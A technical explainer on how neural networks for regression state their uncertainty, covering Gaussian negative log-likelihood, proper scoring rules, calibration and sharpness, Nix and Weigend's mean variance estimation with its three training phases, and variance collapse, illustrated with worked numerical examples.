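# Mean variance estimation and deep evidential regression: how neural networks state their uncertainty and where they misstate it

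## Predictive distributions and what it means for their width to be right

Mean variance estimation (MVE) and deep evidential regression (DER) are two ways of training a neural network to predict a number and estimate how far off it may be. Both are used for regression, where the target is a quantity such as a price, a temperature or the energy of a molecule. An MVE network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution. A DER network outputs four numbers, which are meant to separate noise in the data from uncertainty in the model itself. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (Dai, Adhikari and Wen, 2024) traces the first method to 1994 and the second to 2020. Both are appealing largely because they take little compute, since each needs one trained network and one pass through it per prediction. Judging whether to rely on the resulting uncertainty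 is harder, and requires first defining what makes a statement of uncertainty correct.

### From one number to a distribution

An ordinary regression network takes an input $x$ and returns a single number. Suppose it estimates that a parcel will arrive in 50 hours, and the recipient leaves home in 55. The estimate alone is little help in deciding whether to make other arrangements. If delivery times for parcels like this one follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centered on 50 hours with a standard deviation of 3 hours, about 5% of such parcels arrive too late. With a standard deviation of 10 hours, about 31% do. The sensible decision probably differs between the two cases, even though the point prediction is the same.

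Some algorithms need the spread as an input. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (Levi, Gispan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Kalman filter, a tracking algorithm that combines past and present estimates of an object's position. The filter uses each estimate's variance to set its weight, so a variance that is too small gives a bad measurement too much weight.

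The *predictive distribution* is the probability distribution a model gives for the unknown target $y$ at one input $x$. The usual choice is a Gaussian,

$$y \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \sigma^2(x)\big),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted mean and $\sigma(x)$ the predicted standard deviation, which sets the width. Intervals follow directly. A Gaussian holds about 68% of its probability within one standard deviation of the mean and 95% within 1.96, so a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3 give a 95% interval from 44.1 to 55.9. Once the target is known, the *residual* is the observed target minus the predicted mean, $y - \mu(x)$.

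The width depends on $x$ because noise is often *heteroscedastic*, meaning that its variance changes with the input. Levi and colleagues built a test problem with such noise, drawing $x$ uniformly between 0.1 and 1 and giving the target a mean of $x$ and a standard deviation also equal to $x$. The noise is ten times as large at $x = 1$ as at $x = 0.1$, so any single width would be wrong for almost every $x$ in the range.

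### Scoring a distribution against one observation

Training data rarely show the distribution of $y$ at a given $x$. They show one draw from it. A loss therefore has to compare a whole distribution with a single number, and the standard one is the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the observed target. For a Gaussian it is

$$\mathrm{NLL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2\pi\sigma^2(x)\big) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

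The second term is the squared residual in units of the stated variance, and it shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. The first term grows with $\sigma$ and so penalises extra width. With a residual of 2, the NLL is 2.92 for a stated $\sigma$ of 1, 2.11 for 2, and 2.43 for 4. If $\sigma$ is the same constant for all inputs, the first term does not affect the mean and, as Dai and colleagues show, minimising the NLL is the same as ordinary least squares.

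For a single observation, the cheapest $\sigma$ is just the size of that observation's residual, which is an absurd description of the noise. The case for the NLL rests on averages. Imagine a forecaster who believes that the target follows a distribution $Q$, reports some distribution $P$, and then pays a penalty $S(P, y)$ once $y$ is known. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the score $S$ as *proper* if the expected penalty satisfies

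$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P, Q,$$

and *strictly proper* if equality holds only for $P = Q$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this as an encouragement to honesty, since a forecaster who faces a strictly proper score can only lose by quoting anything other than her real belief. The NLL, which statisticians call the logarithmic score, is strictly proper.

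In the Gaussian case one can check this by hand. Let the target have true mean $m$ and true variance $s^2$. The expected squared residual is then $s^2 + (m-\mu)^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{NLL}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Any error in the mean raises the numerator, so the best choice is $\mu = m$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero then gives $\sigma^2 = s^2$. Neither step depends on the shape of the true distribution, so minimizing the Gaussian NLL gives the right mean and variance even when the noise is not Gaussian, although the interval $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$ may then contain a share of outcomes other than 95%. If something keeps $\mu$ away from $m$, the best variance becomes $s^2 + (m-\mu)^2$, the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean.

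Squared error is also a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. Every distribution with the right mean gets the same expected penalty, whatever its width, so a network trained on squared error alone learns nothing about how wide its predictive distribution should be.

A regression network must report a different distribution at each input, and Waghmare and Ziegel prove a version of the result for this case. The expected score over inputs and targets together reaches its minimum only when the reported distribution equals the true one at almost every input. The theorem assumes an average over the whole population and a model that can report any distribution at any input, but a real network learns from a finite sample, can represent only some functions, and may stop training well short of the minimum. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores lead to different estimates in finite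 samples and can rank two imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can miss because the target is noisy or because the model is wrong. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from noise in the target, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right model, and more data could reduce it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a coin. Enough tosses reveal the probability of heads, which removes the epistemic uncertainty, but if the coin is fair, the next toss still has a 50% chance of landing heads.

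For a regression example, suppose an instrument measures a fixed quantity with a noise standard deviation of 3. After 9 measurements, the average has a standard error of 1, so a prediction of the tenth reading has variance $9 + 1 = 10$. After 900 measurements, a prediction of the next reading has variance $9 + 0.01 = 9.01$. The extra measurements remove nearly all the uncertainty about the quantity but don't reduce the noise.

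Asking what more data would change is a good working test, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs the model sees. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) warns against treating the two as absolute, because a change of context can turn one into the other. In the parcel example, adding the weather along the route as an input would turn some of the apparent noise into something the network could learn. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty on average but can increase epistemic uncertainty, since the model has more to learn. This dependence on context has limits. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) contrasts a die roll, which a sufficiently detailed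 model could predict, with radioactive decay, which no model could predict under standard quantum mechanics.

The other weakness is that more data of the same kind does not remove all ignorance. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship, for example, stays wrong even after a million points. Haußmann and colleagues count this error as epistemic because a better model would remove it. They also count as epistemic the error that arises when a model is given inputs from outside its training domain, which more of the same data would not fix either.

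The *law of total variance* puts noise and ignorance into one sum. Suppose several models remain plausible after training, each with its own mean $\mu_\theta(x)$ and variance $\sigma_\theta^2(x)$, where $\theta$ labels the model. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\sigma_\theta^2(x)\big]}_{\text{expected noise variance}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mu_\theta(x)\big]}_{\text{variance of the mean}}.$$

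Five equally plausible models of the parcel might have means of 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53 hours and variances of 8, 9, 9, 9 and 10. The average variance, which measures the noise, is 9, and the variance of the means around 50 is $(9+1+0+1+9)/5 = 4$. The total variance is 13, which gives a standard deviation of 3.6 hours and a 95% interval from 42.9 to 57.1 hours. An interval based only on the noise would run from 44.1 to 55.9 hours and leave out the models' disagreement about the mean.

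The five models can come from a *deep ensemble*, which is a set of networks trained separately, typically on the same data from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) averages the networks' Gaussians into a mixture and then summarises the mixture by a single Gaussian, whose variance is exactly the sum above. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, and the Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time. The same input passes through the network many times with different units switched off, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the second term.

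Both methods measure disagreement, which is only a proxy for ignorance. Haußmann and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble can learn similar functions, which makes their spread too small. Networks that share a wrong assumption can also agree closely on a wrong answer. An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for both training and prediction, and Monte Carlo dropout multiplies it for prediction. DER is an attempt to estimate the second term from a single pass.

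### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

The true variance at an input is known only in simulations, so any check on a predicted width must use residuals. These should preferably come from held-out data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to fit whatever is being checked.

The most direct check is *coverage*, the share of observed targets that fall inside the stated intervals. If a model issues 95% intervals, about 95 targets in 100 should land inside them. *Calibration* is the wider notion of agreement between stated uncertainty and the errors that occur, and it comes in several versions. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, use one that applies the coverage idea at every level at once. Write $F_x$ for the cumulative distribution that the model gives at $x$, so that $F_x^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which the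 target should fall with probability $p$. The model has *quantile calibration* if

$$P\big(y \le F_x^{-1}(p)\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

To test calibration, one picks a set of quantile levels, counts how often the target falls below each predicted quantile, and plots the observed frequencies against the stated levels. A calibrated model gives a diagonal line. If only 80 of 100 targets lie below the predicted 95% quantile, the point for that level falls well under the diagonal.

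Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. *Sharpness* is the concentration of the predictive distributions, and it depends only on the forecasts. Kuleshov and colleagues measure it by the average predicted variance. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated, and supports this with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws $\mu_t$ from a standard Gaussian and then the outcome from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, 1)$. An ideal forecaster knows $\mu_t$ and reports $\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, 1)$. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu_t$ and always reports the long-run distribution of the outcomes, $\mathcal{N}(0, 2)$. The two forecasters look the same on a test equivalent to the calibration plot.

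A third forecaster's stated frequencies also match the observed ones to within about 0.3 percentage points, even though every one of its reports is wrong, because its errors nearly cancel. Its mean is half a unit too high in a third of the reports and half a unit too low in another third. In the remaining third, its variance is 1.69 instead of 1.

The NLL distinguishes the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, with expected values of 1.42 and 1.77, because a strictly proper score responds to both calibration and sharpness. But a poor NLL can come from a bad mean, a bad width or a target that is hard to predict, and a user can't tell which from the NLL alone.

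### Right on average, right by stated width, right at each input

A stated width can be held to three standards, each stricter than the last. The weakest requires the right coverage on average over all inputs. Haußmann and colleagues call this marginal coverage and stress that it implies nothing about coverage for any particular input.

A model can pass a test of average coverage even if its predicted width is wrong at every input. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half. The model predicts the correct mean everywhere, but it also predicts a standard deviation of 2.52 everywhere, so its 95% interval extends 4.94 to either side of the mean. The interval contains practically every target in the low-noise half and 90% of targets in the high-noise half, which averages to the required 95%. But the predicted standard deviation is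 about two and a half times the true value in the low-noise half and 16% too small in the high-noise half, where 10% of targets fall outside the interval instead of 5%.

A full calibration plot would reveal this model's miscalibration, because its 50% intervals hold about 67% of the targets. Replacing its Gaussian with the pooled distribution of all residuals easily fixes this at every level, but doesn't help the user much because the predicted distribution is still the same at every input. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that intervals of uniform width can be calibrated in their sense but are then less useful for finding the inputs where a model is unsure.

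The second demand is the right error size among predictions that carry the same stated width. Levi and colleagues proposed it as a replacement for quantile calibration, and the usual name is *variance calibration*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \,\big|\, \sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2\big] = \sigma^2 \quad \text{for every stated } \sigma^2.$$

If a model predicts a standard deviation of 3 for a group of inputs, the root-mean-square residual in that group should be 3. Exact values of $\sigma$ rarely repeat, so in practice we sort held-out examples by predicted standard deviation, divide them into bins, and compare the root of the mean predicted variance in each bin with the root-mean-square residual. The average of the relative gaps over the bins is the *expected normalized calibration error*. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) lists this and the calibration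 score of Kuleshov and colleagues as the two most prominent measures of their kind for regression.

Levi and colleagues wanted the change because, as they showed, a model can have perfect quantile calibration even when its widths are random. In their algebraic example, the target is a standard Gaussian, and the forecast is a Cauchy distribution (a bell curve with very heavy tails) whose width comes from an independent random draw. The stated and observed frequencies match at every level. They also trained a network to predict the target in the test problem described earlier, attached standard deviations drawn at random between 1 and 10, and applied the correction method of Kuleshov and colleagues. The calibration plot was almost perfectly diagonal even though the widths were unrelated to the noise, but the failure was immediately visible in the binned comparison.

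Levi and colleagues also point out that a model can pass the variance calibration test while predicting the same width for every input. All its predictions then fall into one group, and it passes if that width equals the overall root-mean-square residual. In the example of quiet and noisy inputs, this width is 2.24. The resulting 95% intervals would cover about 93% of targets, so variance calibration does not strictly guarantee correct coverage either. Because a constant width can pass, Levi and colleagues also report how much the predicted widths vary across inputs, as a secondary diagnostic.

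Ideally, the width would be right at each input. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, explain why even a well-calibrated model can fall short of this. A calibrated model can be wrong at individual inputs as long as its errors cancel over all the inputs it treats alike. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of input, one with a true mean of $-2$ and the other with a true mean of $+2$, both with a noise variance of 1. The calibrated prediction for both is a mean of 0 and a variance of $1 + 4 = 5$. Squared residuals average 5, so the model passes the variance test. But only 1 of those 5 units is noise. The other 4 come from the model's failure to separate the two kinds of input, and a better model would remove them.

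Testing this third demand directly is nearly impossible, because most inputs occur only once and we can tell very little about a width from a single residual. Haußmann and colleagues note that guaranteeing coverage at every input is impossible in general without assumptions about the data. The remaining option is to check coverage in subgroups chosen by something other than the stated width, such as a region of the input space, but the results are noisy when the subgroups are small. With 100 targets in a subgroup, chance alone moves an observed coverage of 95% by about two percentage points in either direction, and often by four.

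### Too narrow and too broad

A stated width is *too narrow*, or overconfident, for a group of inputs when the stated standard deviation is smaller than the root-mean-square residual on those inputs, and *too broad*, or underconfident, when it is larger. If the noise is Gaussian and the predicted mean is correct, the consequences of a wrong width depend on the ratio of the stated to the true standard deviation.

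| Stated ÷ true standard deviation | Share inside the "95%" interval | Share inside the "68%" interval | Extra expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 38% | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 58% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 95% | 68% | 0 |
| 1.25 | 98.6% | 79% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 95% | 0.32 |

If a model predicts half the true standard deviation, its 95% interval covers only about 67% of the targets, so a third fall outside where the user expected one in twenty. If it predicts double, the interval covers nearly 100% and misses roughly one target in 11,000. Excess width is therefore hard to measure at the 95% level. On a test set of 1,000 examples, a model that doubles the true width and one that triples it will most likely both show no misses, so the 68% interval is a better check for excess width. Halving the width raises the expected NLL about two and a half times as much as doubling it, because the squared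 residual is divided by a variance that is four times too small.

The table assumes that the predicted mean is correct, which it isn't in real networks. Suppose a network correctly predicts a noise standard deviation of 3, but its mean is off by 4. The root-mean-square residual is then 5, and the 95% interval covers about 73% of the targets. The width matches the noise exactly but is much too narrow to show how far off the prediction may be.

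## Mean variance estimation: the network and its loss

In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), Nix and Weigend proposed adding a second output unit to an ordinary regression network so that it predicts a variance as well as a mean. A dataset contains targets but no correct variances to learn from, so Nix and Weigend trained both outputs on the Gaussian NLL, which is still the standard approach. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, includes this loss as a built-in function and cites their paper in its documentation.

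### The second output

The unit for the mean computes a weighted sum of the activations in a hidden layer, as in most regression networks. The unit for the variance takes one further step:

$$\sigma^2(x) = \exp\Big(\sum_k w_k h_k(x) + b\Big),$$

where the $h_k(x)$ are activations of hidden units, the $w_k$ are their weights and $b$ is an offset. The exponential keeps the variance positive whatever the weights are. It also means that the weighted sum is the logarithm of the variance. Some later networks use the softplus function $\ln(1+e^z)$ instead, which is also positive everywhere but grows much more slowly.

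Nix and Weigend gave the variance unit its own hidden layer, with connections from both the raw input and the hidden layer behind the mean. An example from *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why. Suppose $y = a x_1 + b x_2^2\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, so that the mean depends only on $x_1$ and the spread only on $x_2$. A hidden layer trained only to predict the mean can drop $x_2$ without losing accuracy, and then no weighting of its units can recover the variance. A direct connection from the input keeps $x_2$ available to the variance unit's hidden layer.

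In Nix and Weigend's experience, a variance unit without its own hidden layer gave worse results. Yet according to *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023), people now typically leave out that layer and just add a second output node to the network that predicts the mean.

### What each gradient does

Write $r = y - \mu(x)$ for the residual. Apart from a constant, the loss for one example is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and its derivatives are

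$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{NLL}}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

Gradient descent moves each output against the derivative of the loss, so the predicted mean moves towards the target. The predicted variance rises when it is below the squared residual and falls when it is above. The squared residual therefore serves as the target for the variance, which the data do not provide. Nix and Weigend point out that this update is equivalent to training a separate network whose targets are the squared errors.

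The loss can push the variance up more strongly than it can push it down. The network outputs the log variance, so the relevant derivative is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r^2/\sigma^2)$, which never exceeds one half but has no lower bound. With a residual of 2 and a stated variance of 1, the derivative is $-1.5$, which pushes the variance up strongly. With the same residual and a stated variance of 16, it is $0.375$, which pushes the variance down more weakly.

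A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of a variance. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) notes that if the mean is known, the maximum-likelihood variance at an input with one observation is that observation's squared residual. The method is workable because a reasonably smooth network gives similar variances to similar inputs, and so ends up near the average squared residual in a neighbourhood. If four similar inputs have residuals of 1, $-2$, 3 and 0, the best shared variance is $(1+4+9+0)/4 = 3.5$. With Gaussian noise and a correct mean, an average over $n$ squared residuals has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$. For fifty similar inputs, the relative standard error is about 20% for the variance and about 10% for the standard deviation.

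The variance also affects how the mean learns, because the mean's gradient contains a factor of $1/\sigma^2$. Examples with a smaller predicted variance therefore count for more, which Nix and Weigend call *weighted regression*. This helps when the variances are right. For example, if two measurements of the same quantity have noise variances of 1 and 9, their plain average has a variance of $(1+9)/4 = 2.5$, while an average weighted by $1/\sigma^2$ has a variance of 0.9. Sluijterman and colleagues give the general result for linear models: weighting by the inverse of the true noise variance gives the most precise unbiased linear estimate.

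Whether neural networks benefit in practice is less clear. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, added a second output for the width to three electricity-price forecasting models. Across five markets and two error measures, the point forecasts improved in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by 16.5% for one model, but that model used a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. It fell by about 3% and 4% for the two Gaussian models, which Cataldo trained with a modified NLL that weakens the weighting. Cataldo also cites a 2023 study by Stirn and colleagues in which learning the variance worsened the point predictions of four smaller networks. One likely reason for these mixed results is that early in training, a large predicted variance in a region can simply mean that the network has not yet fitted it, and the weighting then slows learning there.

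### What the loss rewards

As the previous section showed, the expected NLL is lowest when the predicted variance equals the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the best predicted variance is 1 + 2² = 5. Yi and Bessa (2025) prove this for a trained network in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* and note that it holds whether the network learns the mean and variance together or one after the other.

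So the variance output includes the model's misspecification as well as the noise, though much of the literature calls it aleatoric uncertainty. Nix and Weigend described it from the start as the sum of the two. The effect of misspecification is clearest when the target has no noise. Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, trained MVE networks to predict molecular energies that come from a deterministic calculation. The same molecule in the same configuration always has the same energy, so the true noise variance is zero and the whole variance output reflects what the network failed to fit.

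A variance of 5 is right for someone who wants to know how large the error will be, but it misleads someone deciding whether to collect more data. The right variance also doesn't guarantee the right interval. In this example, the 95% interval extends 4.38 to either side of a mean that is off by 2. With Gaussian noise, it contains 99.1% of targets, and practically all the misses are on one side.

A deep ensemble adds the variance of its members' means to their average stated variance, so if the stated variance already includes errors of the mean, some of that error is counted twice. Tolloso and colleagues show that if each network's stated variance matched its squared error, the ensemble's total variance would exceed the squared error of the averaged prediction by twice the variance of the means. The five parcel models, for example, had an average variance of 9 and a variance of 4 among their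 means. If the 9 were their average squared error, averaging their predictions would cut the squared error to $9 - 4 = 5$, but the ensemble's total variance would be 13. On new data, Tolloso and colleagues often saw the opposite problem, because the stated variances were far too small.

The expected NLL also gives the price of a wrong width. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) divides an expected score into the part that even the true distribution would incur and an *excess risk* from reporting something else. Let $\rho$ be the stated standard deviation divided by the true one, and let $\delta$ be the error of the mean in units of the true standard deviation. For Gaussian noise, the excess is

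$$\ln\rho + \frac{1+\delta^2}{2\rho^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

With a correct mean, this gives the increases in loss shown in the earlier table, which are 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for half the true standard deviation and 0.32 for double. A standard deviation ten times too small adds about 47 nats, whereas one ten times too large adds 1.8. The loss is quite flat near the optimum, and a standard deviation 10% too large adds less than 0.01.

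The formula also shows why the network predicts a variance of 5 rather than 1 when its mean is off by two standard deviations. Predicting only the noise variance ($\rho = 1$) gives an excess loss of 2.0 nats, while predicting a variance of 5 ($\rho = \sqrt{5}$) reduces the excess to 0.80. Removing the rest would require a more accurate mean.

### Three phases of training

Nix and Weigend warned against training both outputs from the start. If the variance has much influence early on, the network treats whatever it fits first as low-noise data and gives the rest little weight. They therefore trained in three phases, after randomly splitting the data into equal halves, A and B.

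1. **The mean.** Hold the variance constant and train the mean on A, which amounts to ordinary least squares. Stop when the squared error on B reaches its minimum.
2. **The variance.** Freeze the weights from the first phase, attach the variance unit with its hidden layer, and train it on B to predict the squared errors. Stop when the error of these predictions on A levels off or starts to rise. The variance unit's offset starts at the logarithm of the mean squared error on B.
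3. **Both together.** Split the data again into two new halves, unfreeze all the weights and minimise the full NLL on one half. Stop when the NLL reaches its minimum on the other.

The halves swap roles in the second phase because the network has already fitted its mean to A. Its residuals on A are therefore smaller than its errors on new inputs, and they are all zero if the mean passes through every point in A. A variance unit trained on these residuals would learn too small a variance. The residuals on B represent the errors on new inputs much better, though not perfectly, because B was used to decide when to stop the first phase.

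The third phase removes part of this protection. It trains both outputs on the same half of the data, so the variance output again learns from residuals that shrink as the mean output is fitted. The main remaining safeguard is early stopping.

Yi and Bessa's analysis supports starting with the mean. For a fixed mean, the loss is convex in the log variance $v$, because its second derivative is $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2e^{-v}$, which is never negative. When the mean can vary too, the matrix of second derivatives has determinant $-\tfrac{1}{2}r^2e^{-2v}$. This is negative for any nonzero residual, so the joint loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The argument applies only to the network's outputs, since even ordinary least squares is not convex in a neural network's weights.

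Nix and Weigend did not compare their procedure with training everything at once. Sluijterman and colleagues made that comparison much later, because many popular methods now skip the first phase. They tested a *warm-up*, which trains only the mean at first, on seven standard datasets. With the same penalty on large weights in both parts of the network, the warm-up reduced the root-mean-square error from 8.87 to 1.00 on the yacht data and from 2.20 to 0.85 on the energy data. On some other datasets it made little difference or gave slightly worse results. Penalizing the variance part more strongly than the mean part often helped too. With separately chosen penalties, the error on the energy data fell to 0.47 even without a warm-up.

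After the warm-up, it did not clearly matter whether they kept the mean frozen or trained both outputs together. Their experiments provide less evidence about the exchange of halves, because their warm-up trained the mean and the variance on the same data.

### Two experiments

Nix and Weigend's first experiment used synthetic data, so that they could compare the network with the truth. The inputs were uniform between 0 and $\pi/2$, and the targets had mean $\sin(3x)\sin(5x)$ and Gaussian noise with variance

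$$s^2(x) = 0.02 + 0.25\,[1-\sin(5x)]^2.$$

The noise standard deviation thus ranges from 0.14 to about 1.0. The network had ten hidden units for the mean and ten more for the variance. Nix and Weigend trained it on 1,000 examples and evaluated it on 100,000 new ones.

| Model | Squared error ÷ variance of targets | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|
| After phase 1 | 0.593 | 0.882 |
| After phase 2 | 0.593 | 0.566 |
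| After phase 3 | 0.570 | 0.462 |
| True mean and variance | 0.563 | 0.441 |

After the first phase, the NLL was 0.44 above that of the true model. Learning the variance reduced this excess to 0.13 without changing the mean, and joint training reduced it to 0.02. The mean also improved in the third phase, mostly where the noise was low, but became slightly less accurate where the noise was high, as expected from weighted regression.

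The predicted standard deviations were nearly right, but slightly too small. Of the new residuals, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.4% and 95.4% for the true model. With 100,000 test points, the gap of 1.4 percentage points at one standard deviation is unlikely to be due to chance.

These are averages over all inputs, which a constant width can sometimes match, so it helps that Nix and Weigend also correlated the predicted standard deviations with the absolute residuals. The correlation was 0.55, close to the 0.58 obtained with the true standard deviations. Even the true values correlate imperfectly with the residuals, because a noisy input can still produce a small residual by chance. On this evidence the method works very well, though the conditions were close to ideal, with a single input variable, Gaussian noise, and plenty of data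 for a small network.

The second, harder experiment used 1,000 measurements of a laser's intensity from a forecasting competition, and the task was to predict the next value from 25 past ones. The noise was tiny and roughly constant, consisting of rounding errors of at most 0.5, so any larger predicted width would reflect the network's own errors. Nix and Weigend interpolated between the measurements to obtain 31,200 training patterns and did not let the variance fall below 0.25.

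On the training data, 69.4% of residuals fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.9% within two, almost exactly as expected for a Gaussian. On about 24,000 new points, the shares fell to 63.1% and 88.0%, so residuals beyond two standard deviations were more than twice as common. The correlation between predicted standard deviations and residuals also fell, from 0.56 to 0.37, so the standard deviations were less informative about where the errors were.

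The mean's relative squared error was 0.0139 on the new points, compared with 0.0013 on the old ones, and the stated variance did not rise enough to match. The interpolation may have made this worse, because exchanging the random halves would have offered little protection if they contained nearly identical patterns.

Multiplying these widths by a single factor would not have corrected them either. If the errors were Gaussian, 63.1% coverage at one standard deviation would mean the width is 10% too small, but 88.0% coverage at two would mean it is 22% too small. Either the errors had heavier tails than a Gaussian or the widths were too small by different amounts for different inputs. Nix and Weigend acknowledge that the errors were not Gaussian.

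### When the noise is not Gaussian

An MVE network can predict only a symmetric bell curve, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. Suppose the parcel from the previous section still has a mean delivery time of 50 hours and a standard deviation of 3, but the times follow an exponential distribution that starts at 47 hours and has a long tail of late arrivals. The network would correctly predict a mean of 50 and a variance of 9, which give a 95% interval of 44.1 to 55.9 hours.

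The interval contains $1 - e^{-2.96} = 94.8\%$ of arrivals, so it would pass a simple coverage check, but all the misses are late parcels. The Gaussian implies a 2.5% chance of arrival after 55.9 hours, while the true chance is 5.2%. About a quarter of the interval lies before 47 hours, when no parcel can arrive. The problem is easier to see at other levels. The 68% interval, from 47 to 53 hours, contains 86% of arrivals. The Gaussian puts 0.13% of the probability more than three standard deviations above the mean, while the exponential puts 1.8% there.

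The training loss does not reveal this, because its expected value depends only on the means and variances of the forecast and the true distribution. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) derives this result for the *Dawid–Sebastiani score*, a rescaled version of the Gaussian NLL that statisticians use for forecasts of any shape. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that the score is proper but not strictly proper. The NLL itself is strictly proper, but that helps only if the model can output the true distribution, and an MVE network can output only Gaussians.

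Comparing different families of distributions does expose the error. In the parcel example, the best Gaussian's expected NLL is 0.42 nats higher than the true exponential's, a larger increase than doubling the width of a correct Gaussian would cause. When the right family is unclear, Cataldo recommends comparing the candidates' full NLLs on validation data, including the constants that training can ignore. Nix and Weigend note that any single-peaked distribution with adjustable parameters could replace the Gaussian in their method.

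## Why stated variances come out too small

The widths from Nix and Weigend's laser network were nearly perfect on its training data but clearly too small on new data. MVE networks with plenty of capacity usually understate the variance, because the variance output learns from training residuals, which are smaller than the errors on new targets. In the extreme case, the stated variance goes to zero, a failure called *variance collapse*.

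### How the variance collapses

Early in training the mean fits poorly, so the residuals and the stated variance are both large. As the mean improves, the residuals shrink and so does the variance. This decrease is correct as long as the network is learning a real pattern. But a network with enough weights can also fit the noise in individual targets, which drives its training residuals below the noise level and towards zero. Once the residuals are negligible, the derivative of the loss with respect to the log variance stays close to one half however small the variance becomes, so nothing in the loss stops training from reducing the variance further.

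Variance collapse also destabilises the mean, as Stirn and Knowles (2021) explain in *Variational Variance*. The mean's gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma^2$, so a residual of 0.01 at a variance of 0.0001 gives the same gradient as a residual of 100 at a variance of 1. The effective learning rate therefore rises as the mean improves, but training on random batches needs a falling learning rate to converge.

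*Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the network fits even one target exactly and can change the variance at that input alone, the loss falls without limit as that variance shrinks. The loss for that point is then $\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so cutting $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.001 lowers it by 6.9 nats. Simplifying the mean does not rule this out, because even a constant mean can pass exactly through one target by chance.

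The NLL is still strictly proper, because that property concerns the expected loss. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) makes explicit that the loss has no lower bound only on a finite dataset. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a new target at the fitted input will almost certainly land some distance from the predicted mean, and with a stated $\sigma$ of 0.001 the expected loss is about 500,000 nats.

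### A milder case

Variances can be much too small without collapsing. Take ordinary least squares with 100 data points, 50 parameters and a noise variance of 1, and suppose that the linear model is correct. The fit adjusts its 50 parameters to get as close as possible to 100 noisy targets, and in doing so absorbs half of the noise variance. With $n$ points and $p$ parameters, the averages over the training inputs are

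$$\text{training residual variance} = 1 - \frac{p}{n}, \qquad \text{error variance on new targets} = 1 + \frac{p}{n}.$$

The absorbed noise is missing from the training residuals, so their variance is only 0.5. It also remains in the fitted mean as an error, which adds to the fresh noise in new targets at the same inputs and brings their error variance to 1.5. A variance learned from the training residuals is therefore a third of the error variance on new targets. The nominal 95% interval extends $1.96 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 1.39$ to either side, but the errors have a standard deviation of 1.22, so the interval covers about 74% of new targets.

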